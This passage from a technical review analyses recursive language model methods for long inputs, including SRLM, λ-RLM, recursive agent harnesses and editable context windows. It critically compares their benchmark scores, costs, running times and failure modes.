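On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, sub-calls now hurt wherever they had helped before, and vice versa. The simplest explanation is that sub-calls at depth 1 make little difference on these tests and both teams were mostly measuring noise. Neither Qwen3-Coder's 66.0 on CodeQA nor GPT-5's 65.2 is strong evidence about whether sub-calls help.

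Sub-calls improved the OOLONG score in all four comparisons, but GPT-5's gain shrank from 20 points to 2.5, mainly because the version without sub-calls scored 50.5 instead of 36.0. The four gains average 8.4 points, which is a more believable estimate than 20.

Alizadeh and colleagues suggest instead that a model already good at long inputs may not need sub-calls, since they helped Qwen3-Coder on every test and GPT-5 on only one. Another possible reason is that GPT-5's sub-calls went to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model, while Qwen3-Coder called itself. When GPT-5 delegates a difficult document, it may get a worse reading than its own. Running GPT-5 in both roles would help distinguish between the two explanations.

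### Choosing among eight runs

The rerun served as a baseline for Apple's own method, SRLM (Self-Reflective Program Search for Long Context). An RLM makes a single run, and a model that starts with a bad plan may never recover. SRLM makes eight attempts at the same task and chooses one using only information from the runs themselves. It can run with or without sub-calls.

The eight runs are independent, and they differ because the model's output is partly random. At each step, the model also states its confidence as a number up to 100. When all the runs have finished, SRLM finds the most common answer and discards every run that gave a different one. It then scores each remaining run p:

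s(p) = VC(p) × Len(p)

Len(p) is the number of tokens the model wrote during the run, including its reasoning. VC(p), the "verbalized confidence", is the sum of log(confidence / 100) over all the steps. The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so VC(p) is at most zero, and so is the score. SRLM picks the run with the highest score, meaning the one closest to zero. (The paper's text calls lower values better, but its formula takes the maximum, and only the maximum favours confident, short runs as intended.)

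Suppose run A has three steps with confidences of 90, 95 and 90, and a length of 4,000 tokens. Run B also has three steps, with confidences of 80, 90 and 70, but only 3,000 tokens. With natural logarithms:

VC(A) = ln 0.90 + ln 0.95 + ln 0.90 = −0.262, so s(A) = −0.262 × 4,000 = −1,048

VC(B) = ln 0.80 + ln 0.90 + ln 0.70 = −0.685, so s(B) = −0.685 × 3,000 = −2,055

SRLM chooses run A, whose higher confidence outweighs its extra length.

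The formula has some odd consequences. A run with a confidence of 100 at every step scores zero, the best possible score, however long it is. Below 100, extra steps lower the score even when confidence is high. For example, ten steps at 95 give a VC of −0.51, worse than the −0.45 from two steps at 80.

More importantly, the score as written compares only runs that gave the most common answer, so the user gets that answer whichever run is chosen. The score can change the outcome only if answers tie for first place, for example when three runs give one answer, three give another and two give something else. Alizadeh and colleagues nevertheless report that the full method beat majority voting alone. Either ties are common on these tests or their software does something that the formula leaves out. A count of the ties would help show which is true.

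| Root model | Test | RLM, one run | SRLM with sub-calls | SRLM without sub-calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | CodeQA | 59.5 | 68.9 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5 | BrowseComp-Plus | 86.0 | 92.4 | 94.6 |
| GPT-5 | OOLONG | 53.0 | 65.5 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | CodeQA | 59.8 | 64.9 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | BrowseComp-Plus | 37.1 | 59.7 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG | 45.7 | 51.8 | 45.9 |

The abstract's "up to 22%" refers to Qwen3-Coder on BrowseComp-Plus, where SRLM with sub-calls scored 22.6 percentage points higher than the RLM. The other five gains from SRLM with sub-calls range from 5.1 to 12.5 points.

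Voting probably explains much of the largest gain. A wrong answer to a question like the one about the festival could be almost anyone's name, so two runs that agree are likely to be right. If every run had an independent 37% chance of success, at least two of the eight would find the right answer 86% of the time. The real improvement is smaller because the model gets some questions wrong on nearly every attempt.

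### Is recursion the main driver?

Alizadeh and colleagues argue that recursion isn't the main source of an RLM's performance. Their main evidence is that SRLM without sub-calls scored higher than an RLM with them in five of the six comparisons above and 0.8 points lower in the other.

But this compares eight runs with one. The eight run in parallel, so the user waits about as long as for a single run, and the claim of an equal time budget is fair in that sense. However, they use roughly eight times as many tokens. The comparison shows that seven extra attempts usually help more than sub-calls, but it doesn't show that sub-calls don't help.

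Comparing SRLM with and without sub-calls is a better test, because both versions get eight runs. Sub-calls raised scores in four of the six comparisons: all three with Qwen3-Coder, and GPT-5 on OOLONG. Qwen3-Coder gained 9.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus, or about 14 more correct answers. Sub-calls lowered GPT-5's scores on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, as they had in the single runs.

The other argument for the Python session compares the gain from each stage. On CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder scored 20.0 with the whole input in its prompt, 53.8 with the input in a variable, and 59.8 when it could also make sub-calls, so the variable accounted for 34 of the 40 points gained. This is a good argument for CodeQA, where some inputs don't fit in the context window. On OOLONG, where the inputs do fit, the same model's scores were 36.0, 39.1 and 45.7, so the sub-calls accounted for two thirds of the gain.

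The Apple experiments also leave out OOLONG-Pairs, the benchmark with the strongest evidence for recursion. GPT-5's score on it rose from 43.9 without sub-calls to 76.0 at depth 3. SRLM would be awkward to use on this benchmark because two runs will seldom return exactly the same list of 8,515 pairs. There might be no majority answer, leaving only confidence and length to choose between runs.

The claim that recursion is "not the main driver" is therefore right for finding things in inputs too big for the model's context window, but doubtful for tasks that require a judgement about every line.

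### Shorter inputs

Alizadeh and colleagues also claim that RLMs often do worse than the base model when the input fits in the context window. They tested OOLONG at 13 lengths from about 1,000 to 4 million tokens, with 50 tasks at each length, and all 503 questions of LongBench-v2, which includes CodeQA. Below 131,000 tokens, the RLM often scored lower than the base model, while SRLM did better.

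This seems to contradict the finding that an RLM with GPT-5 consistently wins beyond 16,384 tokens, mostly because the two teams use different length cutoffs. Seven of the 13 OOLONG lengths are below 131,000 tokens, and five of those are at or below 16,384, where Zhang and colleagues don't claim a consistent advantage either. The two teams can disagree only about inputs of roughly 33,000 and 66,000 tokens.

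The analysis also uses "within the context window" loosely to describe its shorter group. It counts inputs of 131,000 tokens as long, even though they fill only half of GPT-5's window. At that length, the Apple team's own RLM scores on OOLONG are 9 to 10 points above the base scores, which the team took from the original experiment. The claim holds for short inputs, but not for all inputs that fit in the window.

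*DAR* (2026), which tests how well agents apply rules, reports a more drastic failure. It used the RLM from DSPy, with the same model in both roles and limits of 10 turns and 50 sub-calls. On a set of airline tasks, GPT-5.1 was right 86.3% of the time when prompted directly, 88.9% in an ordinary agent scaffold and 12.5% as an RLM. On SARA-Numeric, its accuracy fell from 69.2% to 11.4%. On SARA-Binary, which has a fixed set of possible answers, its accuracy barely changed (70.0% to 68.3%), and Qwen3-Coder's improved from 59.1% to 69.7%.

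Such a collapse seems too large to come from a few badly divided inputs. Perhaps the model ran out of turns, or returned its answers in a form that the scoring didn't accept. The experiment shows that running a capable model in this loop can ruin good results, but it has no version without sub-calls, so we can't tell whether recursion caused the collapse.

### Questions about a whole document

Finally, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple conclude that the RLM suits search in well-organised material better than tasks that require broad understanding. Five of LongBench-v2's six categories ask questions about single documents, several documents, past dialogues, program code or structured data, and the sixth tests learning from long sets of examples. Averaged over the two models, the RLM helped most with code and structured data, and less with documents and dialogues. SRLM's gains were more even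 across the categories.

They describe OOLONG as largely search-oriented too, which doesn't quite fit. Its questions have to be understood, but each can be understood on its own, because the category of "What is a tonne?" doesn't depend on the line before it. In a conversation, a reply like "yes, the second one" makes no sense without the earlier message. Putting the two messages in different sub-calls creates the same problem as separating the ship's log from the newspaper in *Dracula*. A root model can reduce the problem by passing notes from one section to the next, if it records the right details.

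The evidence for this pattern is fairly thin, since the 503 questions average only 84 per category. Cao and colleagues' result on LongBench-v2 also fits the pattern, with GPT-5 scoring lower as an RLM than when it read the text directly. But Qwen3.8-27B did much better with the loop on OOLONG-Real, whose inputs are transcripts of conversations. Those questions mostly ask the model to collect and add up events from the conversation, so the kind of question may matter more than the kind of text.

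## Cost, running time and failed runs

Each sub-call costs money and, unless the calls run in parallel, adds to the waiting time. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the RLM's cost as comparable to that of other methods. These are the average costs per question in their experiments, at providers' prices for these 2025 models. The figure after ± is the standard deviation, which shows how much the cost varied between runs.

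| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, whole input | $0.13 ± 0.07 | doesn't fit | $0.14 ± 0.02 | $0.16 ± 0.10 |
| GPT-5, compaction agent | $1.31 ± 1.46 | $0.57 ± 0.10 | $0.13 ± 0.01 | $0.13 ± 0.09 |
| GPT-5, CodeAct with BM25 | $0.06 ± 0.08 | $0.71 ± 1.20 | $0.61 ± 1.06 | $0.75 ± 0.43 |
| GPT-5, RLM without sub-calls | $0.18 ± 0.56 | $0.44 ± 0.90 | $0.37 ± 0.42 | $0.69 ± 1.16 |
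| GPT-5, RLM, depth 1 | $0.11 ± 0.10 | $0.99 ± 1.22 | $0.43 ± 0.85 | $0.33 ± 0.20 |
| Qwen3-Coder, whole input | $0.13 ± 0.08 | doesn't fit | $0.06 ± 0.00 | $0.05 ± 0.01 |
| Qwen3-Coder, compaction agent | $1.26 ± 1.50 | $8.98 ± 2.12 | $0.15 ± 0.01 | $0.05 ± 0.00 |
| Qwen3-Coder, RLM, depth 1 | $0.92 ± 1.23 | $0.84 ± 0.63 | $0.61 ± 0.49 | $1.02 ± 0.52 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.1), input in file | $1.25 ± 0.54 | $2.03 ± 1.49 | $0.98 ± 0.55 | $2.99 ± 1.16 |

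On OOLONG, the RLM with GPT-5 cost three times as much as giving the model the whole input, and on OOLONG-Pairs it cost twice as much. Those costs are "comparable" in a loose sense, but the costs with Qwen3-Coder are not. There the RLM cost ten times as much as giving the model the whole input on OOLONG, and twenty times as much on OOLONG-Pairs.

The choice of model for sub-calls probably explains part of this difference. GPT-5 delegated to GPT-5-mini, which Zhang and colleagues price at about $0.25 per million input tokens. At that rate, reading OOLONG's 131,000 tokens costs about 3 cents, while running GPT-5 on the whole input cost 14 cents. Qwen3-Coder handled its own sub-calls, so delegating did not lower its cost per token.

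Claude Code cost more than the GPT-5 RLM on every test, but that may be due to the prices of Opus 4.1, the model it ran on. The most useful cost comparison would be with OpenCode, a coding agent that roughly matched the RLM's accuracy on three of the four tests, but Zhang and colleagues don't give its costs.

### The price of a large collection

On BrowseComp-Plus, an RLM run with GPT-5 cost $0.99 on average. Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5-mini, the cheaper of the two models, would have cost $1.50 to $2.75 just to read the 6 to 11 million tokens. This comparison is hypothetical because the documents don't fit in GPT-5-mini's context window. Scaling up GPT-5's cost on OOLONG gives roughly $6 to $12 for the same number of tokens.

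The RLM was cheaper because it didn't read everything. Even with nothing spent on the root model, $0.99 buys at most about 4 million tokens of reading at GPT-5-mini's full price, and the smallest collection has 6 million. The saving therefore depends on finding a shortcut, like the keyword search that answered the stew festival question for $0.08.

With GPT-5, the compaction agent, CodeAct with BM25 and the RLM without sub-calls all cost less per question than the $0.99 for the RLM with sub-calls, but they were less accurate. The RLM without sub-calls came closest, scoring 88.0 at $0.44 per question. Adding sub-calls raised the total cost for the 150 questions by about $82 and produced five more correct answers, at more than $16 each. In Apple's rerun of this test, sub-calls slightly lowered the score, so the extra spending may not have improved accuracy.

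The RLM looks better against compaction when the main model also writes the summaries. GPT-5's compaction agent was cheap because GPT-5-nano wrote them. With Qwen3-Coder, which wrote its own summaries, compaction cost $8.98 per question, while the RLM cost $0.84 and scored higher.

### A few very expensive runs

The median RLM run cost less than the median run in which the model was given the whole input. The average was higher because some runs went on far too long. Costs rose sharply towards the 95th percentile, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to runs in which the model struggled to find an answer.

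The standard deviations also show how widely the RLM's costs varied. Giving GPT-5 the whole input cost $0.14 ± 0.02 per question on OOLONG, so a user could predict the price closely. The RLM at depth 2 cost $1.10 ± 3.25. Fifty runs would produce those figures if 49 cost $0.64 each and one cost about $24. The actual costs were probably less lopsided, but at least one run must have cost many times the average.

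Typical runs can be expensive too. Qwen3-Coder's run on the pairs test, in which it built the list but failed to return it, cost $1.12, close to the model's average of $1.02 on that test. Zhang and colleagues often saw Qwen3-Coder check its answers repeatedly, so such waste was probably routine.

### Ten sub-calls or a thousand

For a single simple task, GPT-5 made around ten sub-calls and Qwen3-Coder made hundreds to thousands. But on BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 made more calls than any other model. The small Qwen3-8B tended to make more calls in runs that ended in a wrong answer.

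A run can make many calls and still cost little. The Qwen3-Coder run on OOLONG that made 382 sub-calls in one step cost $0.38 in total, or about a tenth of a cent per call. Zhang and colleagues still think it could have reached the answer with far fewer calls.

The line they added to Qwen3-Coder's prompt is inconsistent. It recommends about 200,000 characters per call, but its example splits 1,000 lines into groups of five, which takes 200 calls. The OOLONG input in that run had 3,182 questions, or roughly 310,000 characters, so the recommended size would require two calls and groups of five would require 637. Qwen3-Coder averaged about 500 calls on the OOLONG questions it answered correctly, which is much closer to the example. Two calls would probably be too few, since each would contain about 1,600 questions and cause the context rot that the RLM is supposed to avoid.

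How a model first splits up the work has a large effect on cost. Qwen3-Coder's original function would have made 3,182 calls, one per question, while its later batches of 30 would need only 107 to cover the whole input. A bad first plan also tends to lower the score, and even if the model recovers, the calls it has already made add to the cost.

### Why runs take so long

In the original experiments, every system made its model calls one after another. Zhang and colleagues found that this caused most of the extremely long RLM runs, which were infrequent. They also warn that running times depend heavily on the machine, the provider's response time and the software, so the timings are weaker evidence about the method than the costs are.

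If each call takes two seconds, 500 calls take almost 17 minutes when run one after another and about one minute when run 16 at a time. Lumer and Paul run all their subagents in parallel, so a batch takes only as long as its slowest subagent, but they didn't measure exact times or costs.

Even with parallel calls, an RLM is slower than an ordinary call. In January 2026, Prime Intellect tested GPT-5-mini with a function that sends a batch of prompts at once. The RLM took significantly longer on all four tasks, which were web research, mathematics, Oolong and copying text exactly, with 50 prompts for each.

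On web research and Oolong, the sub-calls produced many more tokens in total, and GPT-5-mini didn't always use the batch function. When copying text, the model often went through several rounds of corrections. Still, these runs tended to score higher than an ordinary call.

Mathematics is a clearer case of wasted time. GPT-5-mini had the same Python libraries with and without the RLM, so it could have solved the problems the same way, but it wrote more and scored lower as an RLM. Prime Intellect suspected that the model made few sub-calls because each piece of code could run for only 120 seconds. The company raised the limit to 300 and 600 seconds and told the model to use sub-calls for reasoning. GPT-5-mini still made very few, and the instruction lowered its score.

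### What didn't work

Zhang and colleagues list several failures in an appendix, some of them based on small samples. One is that Qwen3-Coder needed a different prompt. Prime Intellect saw a more extreme case of this problem with GLM 4.6, an open model, on web research. Running as an RLM, GLM 4.6 scored almost twice as high as it did without the loop. With added advice to split the question and delegate the parts, it made few sub-calls, and its score fell to just over half its score without the loop. The same advice had helped GPT-5-mini.

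Weak programmers also make poor root models. Qwen3-8B struggled in small-scale tests because it couldn't write good enough code to work with the input.

Strong reasoning doesn't guarantee success either. Qwen3-235B, a larger model that reasons at length before it answers, improved by 8 points on OOLONG, from 30% to 38%, while both main models improved by 12. Its reasoning counts towards the maximum length of each reply, and in several runs it reached that maximum before finishing its output.

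Models also sometimes put a plan instead of an answer in the brackets of `FINAL(...)`, which ends the run before the work is done and gives the user only the plan. When Zhang and colleagues later collected Qwen3-Coder runs to train a smaller model, they found that the models had misused `FINAL` in 16% of the turns and `FINAL_VAR` in 13%. They added minor safeguards, but expect a proper solution to come from training models for the loop.

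Some models delegate too little. In Lumer and Paul's system, the lead agent occasionally answered an Oolong question without starting any subagents. This happened mostly with longer inputs, where the agent was more likely to treat a counting task as a search. Skipping subagents saves money, but delegation should help most on these longer inputs.

### A reproduction with DeepSeek and Kimi

In March 2026, Daren Wang of the Chinese University of Hong Kong published *Think, But Don't Overthink*, the reproduction in which depth 2 did worse than depth 1. Wang ran two open models once each on 20 samples per test.

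| Model | Test | Whole input | RLM, depth 1 | RLM, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | S-NIAH | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2 | S-NIAH | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2 | OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Running times increased much more than scores fell. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to answer an S-NIAH question when given the whole input, 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. Kimi K2's average reached 545.5 seconds at depth 2. But DeepSeek's token use fell from about 25,200 at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2, so the extra time didn't come from more text. Wang suggests that some runs failed early and others got stuck in a series of slow calls.

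Wang describes three types of failure. In the first, the model ignored the input and answered from memory. When asked for the "magic numbers" in an S-NIAH text, DeepSeek at depth 2 once replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. These are the magic numbers of nuclear physics, the counts of protons or neutrons that make a nucleus especially stable.

In the second failed run, after 20 minutes on an OOLONG question, Kimi K2 returned a few lines of Python instead of an answer. The code would have printed "Answer: 5", but it was never run.

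The third is redundant checking. Wang found that DeepSeek kept making new calls to verify results it already had. At depth 2, it spent more than 12 minutes on one OOLONG question and wrote out its labels and tallies step by step instead of giving the short answer the test required.

Without the RLM, DeepSeek scored 0 on OOLONG because of how it formatted its answers. Wang checked the run and found that the model had worked out the answers but put them inside long explanations, which the official scoring rejects. The rise to 42.1 with the RLM therefore doesn't show that the RLM helped DeepSeek understand the input. Kimi K2's 86.6 is a more meaningful baseline, and the RLM lowered it by 27 points.

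Even that result is probably about very short inputs. Wang limited OOLONG inputs to between 1,024 and 65,536 tokens and used the first 20 questions. According to Prime Intellect, the OOLONG data is sorted by length, so the first 20 are likely to be among the shortest. The tally in DeepSeek's 12-minute run, which lists only four abbreviations and three entities, supports this. An input of around 1,000 tokens is too short to cause the problem RLMs are meant to fix. Zhang and colleagues claim a consistent advantage for RLMs only above 16,384 tokens.

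The S-NIAH questions may also have been faulty. The question that produced the nuclear numbers asks for the magic numbers "for unknown", and "unknown" looks like a placeholder for a specific name. A model given the whole text can still find the only magic number in it, but code that searches for "unknown" would find nothing. If other questions had the same fault, it could explain part of the RLM's lower score.

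At first, every Kimi K2 run as an RLM failed because the RLM package didn't recognise the tags Kimi uses to mark off its reasoning. Wang had to add code that removes them.

With 20 samples, the differences between depths 1 and 2 are also small: three questions for DeepSeek on S-NIAH, fewer than two for DeepSeek on OOLONG, and one for Kimi K2 on OOLONG. DeepSeek's drop from 20 correct answers when given the whole input directly to 14 at depth 2 is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a difference that large about 2% of the time. Wang concludes that delays and costs make RLMs hard to justify in large-scale commercial use. The timings strongly support this for short inputs, but they don't show whether waiting several minutes is worthwhile when the input is too long for any model to read at once.

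### Limits and parallel calls

By late 2026, several remedies exist for slow and runaway runs. The simplest is to run calls in parallel. *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, the PyPI page for the June 2026 release, lists parallel batches of inner RLMs, with a setting for how many can run at once.

h4shk4t (2026), in *Make rlm subcalls parallel with thread safety and semaphore*, proposed such a setting in March. Previously, three inner RLMs that took ten seconds each needed about 30 seconds in total. The proposal also caps the whole process at 16 inner RLMs at once, whatever their depth. Without that cap, a limit of four per batch could grow to 16 on the next level and 64 on the one after. Parallel calls shorten the wait but cost just as much, and a model with a bad plan can spend the money faster.

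The code change *feat*, by rawwerks and alexzhang13, added a maximum budget in dollars to the RLM package. Each RLM passes only its remaining budget to the RLMs it starts. If 20 inner RLMs each received a new $1 budget instead, a run with a $1 limit could cost more than $20.

The package can also stop a run after a set time, number of tokens or number of consecutive errors. If it does, the user can still retrieve any partial answer. These limits and the budget are off by default. The only limit on by default is 30 turns, and a single turn can start thousands of calls.

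A spending limit works only if the software can track what each call costs. The documentation for fast_rlm, a separate RLM tool, warns that OpenAI and most other providers don't include the cost in their replies. The tool's spending limit has no effect with those providers, so the documentation recommends limiting tokens instead.

DSPy has stricter defaults, with at most 50 sub-calls and 20 turns. If the turns run out, it tries to extract an answer from the history, which might rescue a run that has done the work but failed to finish properly. The cap on sub-calls would have kept Qwen3-Coder from making hundreds of them, as it often did, but it would also have stopped many of its correct OOLONG runs unless the model used larger batches. Splitting 3,182 questions across 50 calls would put about 64 in each.

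Another way to save money is caching, where a provider charges less for text it has recently processed. Lumer and Paul cite earlier work in which caching cut token costs by up to 80% on long agent tasks. Caching suits their system because all the subagents start by reading the same document. An RLM usually sends a different piece of the input to each sub-call, so only the repeated instructions would be cheaper.

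## Redesigns that limit or extend what the model controls

In an RLM, the root model decides how to split the input, how many calls to make and when to stop. A spending limit can end a run that goes wrong, but it can't improve the model's plan. In 2026, one group took almost all of these decisions away from the model, while others gave each sub-call the tools of a full agent or let the model rewrite its own context window.

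### λ-RLM: ready-made operations instead of code

Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, keep the input in a Python session but don't let the model write any code. Their system, λ-RLM, builds every run from seven operations that people wrote and checked beforehand:

| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| SPLIT | Cuts a text into k parts |
| PEEK | Extracts the text between two positions |
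| MAP | Applies a function to every item in a list |
| FILTER | Keeps the items that pass a test |
| REDUCE | Combines a list of results into one |
| CONCAT | Joins texts together |
| CROSS | Forms every pair from two lists |

A run starts with one model call, in which the model sees the input's length and first 500 characters and picks one of six task types, such as search, aggregation or pairs. Each type has a stored plan. To count complaints in 5,000 messages, for example, the aggregation plan splits the messages, has a model count the complaints in each part, and adds up the counts. The pairs plan has a model label the items, then uses ordinary code to pair up the matching ones, as Qwen3-Coder did with its 131 users.

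A planner then uses arithmetic to choose k, the number of parts per split, and τ, the largest piece a model may receive. The rest of the run is a short recursive function:

```python
def solve(text):
    if len(text) <= tau:
        return call_model(text)
    results = [solve(part) for part in split(text, k)]
    return combine(results)
```

The λ refers to the lambda calculus, a minimal mathematical language in which functions have no names. A function can't call itself by name the way `solve` does, so recursion requires a device called the Y-combinator.

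Because the splitting follows a fixed rule, the depth of the recursion is known in advance. For an input of n tokens it is

d = ⌈log_k(n/τ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Take 128,000 tokens, pieces of at most 8,000 and four parts per split. Then n/τ is 16, and log₄ 16 = 2. The first split makes four parts of 32,000 tokens, the second makes 16 parts of 8,000, and the model reads each one in a separate call. With the call that picked the task type, that makes 17.

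Rounding up the number of splits can add many calls. Splitting an input of 130,000 tokens twice leaves pieces of 8,125 tokens, slightly over the limit, so a third split is needed, raising the number of calls from 16 to 64.

### What the guarantees rest on

Roy and colleagues prove that λ-RLM always finishes. The proof assumes that the model replies to any input that fits in its window and that the other operations always finish. Every split makes the text smaller, so the pieces eventually reach the limit. For the cost bound, they also assume that a longer call never costs less than a shorter one. If combining the results needs no model call, the pieces together cost at most nk/τ times as much as one call with τ tokens. In the example, the bound equals the cost of 64 such calls, four times the actual number.

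These assumptions are reasonable, but the exact count of calls holds only for the simpler plans, because FILTER can remove pieces and some plans use another model call to combine results. A run can also finish on budget and still give a wrong answer.

For accuracy, Roy and colleagues assume that context rot follows a formula:

A(n) = A₀ · ρ^(n/K)

A₀ is the model's accuracy on a very short input, K is its context window, and ρ is the share of that accuracy left when the window is full. Suppose K is 128,000 tokens, A₀ is 95% and ρ is 0.5. The model is then right 47.5% of the time when it reads all 128,000 tokens at once, and about 91% of the time when it reads 8,000. Splitting the input into 8,000-token pieces therefore nearly doubles the accuracy if one piece contains the whole answer.

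But if all 16 pieces have to be right, the chance is 0.91¹⁶, or about 22%, which is worse than reading everything at once. Other numbers give the same result. Under the formula, the chance that n/τ pieces are all right is

A(τ)^(n/τ) = A₀^(n/τ) · ρ^(n/K),

which is never higher than A₀ · ρ^(n/K) when there is more than one piece. Roy and colleagues conclude that λ-RLM's worst-case accuracy falls much more slowly with length than a direct call's. That conclusion counts one possible error per level of recursion, but their own theorem counts one per piece. Their theory therefore supports splitting for questions that a single piece can answer. For totals that depend on every piece, the case has to come from experiments, where a few wrong counts may not change which category is larger.

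### Results by model strength

Roy and colleagues tested nine open models on S-NIAH, OOLONG, OOLONG-Pairs and CodeQA. The inputs had 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, except in CodeQA. Each model handled its own sub-calls. The scores below are averages over the four tests and the three models in each group.

| Models | Whole input | RLM | λ-RLM | Comparisons λ-RLM won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B) | 6.1 | 12.3 | 32.5 | 12 of 12 |
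| Medium (Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x22B) | 18.1 | 31.9 | 48.4 | 11 of 12 |
| Strong (Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-405B, Codestral-22B) | 22.3 | 47.6 | 53.8 | 6 of 12 |

λ-RLM beat the RLM in 29 of 36 comparisons. The largest average gain was 21.9 points, for Qwen3-8B, which brought it level with the much larger Llama-3.3-70B running as an RLM. λ-RLM was also faster in every comparison, by up to 4.1 times when averaged over the tests. The weak models gained most, which fits the earlier finding that Qwen3-8B couldn't write good enough code to be a root model.

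Some of λ-RLM's advantage comes from the people who wrote its plans. Its largest gain, 28.6 points on average, was on OOLONG-Pairs, where its stored plan already contains the shortcut that an RLM has to discover. The same plan couldn't find contradictions between documents, because it labels every item separately and never gives a model two texts together.

Free-form code won seven comparisons, four of them on CodeQA. Roy and colleagues credit strategies that the fixed operations don't allow, such as splitting code at function boundaries or going back to a file after reading others. The margins were only 2.1 to 6.4 points, and each of CodeQA's 23 questions was worth more than 4 points. Still, Llama-3.1-405B did better as an RLM on three of the four tests. λ-RLM had the higher average with that model only because of OOLONG-Pairs.

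The λ-RLM experiments don't seem to match the published procedure, which sends any prompt that fits in the model's window straight to the model. The Llama models have windows of 128,000 tokens, so λ-RLM should have scored the same as the model alone on most of the inputs. Yet on OOLONG-Pairs, Llama-3.1-405B scored 0.2 alone and 64.3 with λ-RLM. Perfect scores on the longest of the five input lengths would add only 20 points to the average, so the runs must have split shorter inputs too.

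The baselines are also oddly low. Llama-3.1-405B scored 35.2 on S-NIAH when given the whole input, while DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 scored 100 on the same test in the Hong Kong reproduction. The size of the gains is uncertain, even if the ranking holds.

The best number of parts is also unclear. A theorem in the paper gives two as the cheapest choice, but the detailed planner uses a different formula, and Roy and colleagues describe two as too few when discussing an experiment with random values. The choice matters, because Qwen3-8B's OOLONG score fell from 48.3 to 31.5 in that experiment. Their worked example splits a 131,000-token OOLONG input into five parts and costs $0.17. They contrast this with an RLM run that cost $1.12, but that appears to be Qwen3-Coder's failed run on OOLONG-Pairs, a different task.

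### A full agent in every sub-call

Lumer and colleagues, of the accounting firm PwC, object that λ-RLM's fixed structure can't adapt to the workload and that its sub-calls have no tools. In their Recursive Agent Harness, each subagent has its own isolated workspace and can open files, run code, search the web and start more subagents. The subagents write their results to files, a script combines them, and the lead agent receives only what the script prints.

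The difference matters when a sub-call needs information beyond the text it is given. For example, a plain model can tell whether a customer message is a complaint, but a subagent could also look up the order and check whether the parcel arrived late.

With GPT-5 in every role, the system scored 81.4 on OOLONG, 9.6 points above Codex's published score and 17 above the RLM's. Lumer and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.2 to 14.8 points for the lead over Codex. That interval ignores any uncertainty in Codex's score, so the real uncertainty is larger, but the lead is probably not due to chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same system scored 89.8.

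With GPT-5, the system scored lower on longer inputs, averaging about 93 on those of up to 64,000 tokens and about 66 on those of 131,000 to 4 million. Lumer and colleagues report gains over Codex at every length, but they compare each score with Codex's average over all lengths, 71.75. The system scored below that average at 262,000 tokens and at one, two and four million. Each length has only 14 to 16 tasks, and Codex may also do worse on long inputs. Codex's scores at each length would show whether the system keeps its advantage on long inputs, which need delegation most.

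It is also unclear whether the tools caused the gain. OOLONG mostly requires judgements about short pieces of text, which a model can make without tools. The two systems may have divided the entries differently. Lumer and colleagues also used an extra GPT-5 call to put each answer into the required format, although they say most answers already had it. They didn't test subagents without tools. Running the same scripts with plain model calls would separate the effect of the tools from that of splitting the work well.

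### A context window the model can edit

An RLM keeps the input out of the context window, but the root model's history still grows with every turn. Shao and colleagues, at the University of Washington, Meta and MIT, made that history editable in September 2026. Their Context Language Models keep a copy of the context window in a file that the model can edit with ordinary shell commands. On the next turn, the model reads the edited version. If it makes no edit, the program adds the new text at the end as usual.

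Suppose GPT-5 had printed 20 excerpts in its search for the stew festival, and only one was useful. It could replace the other 19 with a line listing the failed searches. In the experiments, models wrote loops that did this kind of cleaning. One model managing subagents on a mathematics problem updated a scoreboard of their progress 163 times and kept its context at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens.

Shao and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions with a context limit of 32,000 tokens and no special training. It scored 59.4% when it could edit its context. The abstract's "11.4% higher accuracy" is a relative gain over the best rival, a summarising method modelled on Codex, so the rival must have scored about 53.3%. That is a lead of about six percentage points, achieved with 21.5% less computation.

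An RLM was among the other methods in this comparison, so it scored no higher than about 53%. Qwen3.8-27B later scored 64.8 as an RLM on the same benchmark, but it is a newer model and was tested in a different set-up, so its score doesn't reverse the result. The tight limit favours methods that free up space, and a larger window would probably narrow the gap. Shao and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary, since an RLM could both keep the documents in a variable and edit its history.

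A server normally saves its calculations for text it has already processed, but an edit in the middle of the context forces it to redo the calculations for everything after that point. In an example with a 20,000-token context, a turn that edits the middle takes about four times as much computation as one that only adds text. Shao and colleagues reduced total computation on BrowseComp-Plus by 35% by reusing the saved calculations for unchanged text after an edit. This is an approximation, because those calculations still reflect the context before the edit, but it didn't lower the scores.

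Smaller models need training to edit their context well. In one set-up, Qwen3.5-9B scored 28.8% on BrowseComp-Plus with an editable context and 34.7% with automatic summaries. Reinforcement learning raised these scores to 42.5% and 42.1%, respectively. After training, editing worked about as well as summaries but used 39% less computation.

A test at NVIDIA supports the general idea of letting models control their context. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Cabral (2026) let models decide when to compact their context and what to remove. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT 6.1's score on a document research test rose from 21% to 56%. Models differed widely in how often they used this ability and how much they removed.

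The model may not need to edit freely. In *Editing as Language* (2026), the model writes its edits in a fixed format, and a program checks that each one refers to a real block of text that the model is allowed to change. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) instead saves the full history in a text file that the model can search, so the model can remove something from its window without losing it for good. A trained Qwen3.5-9B scored 95% to 97% on ContextBench with this method, compared with at most 21% for methods that discard text.

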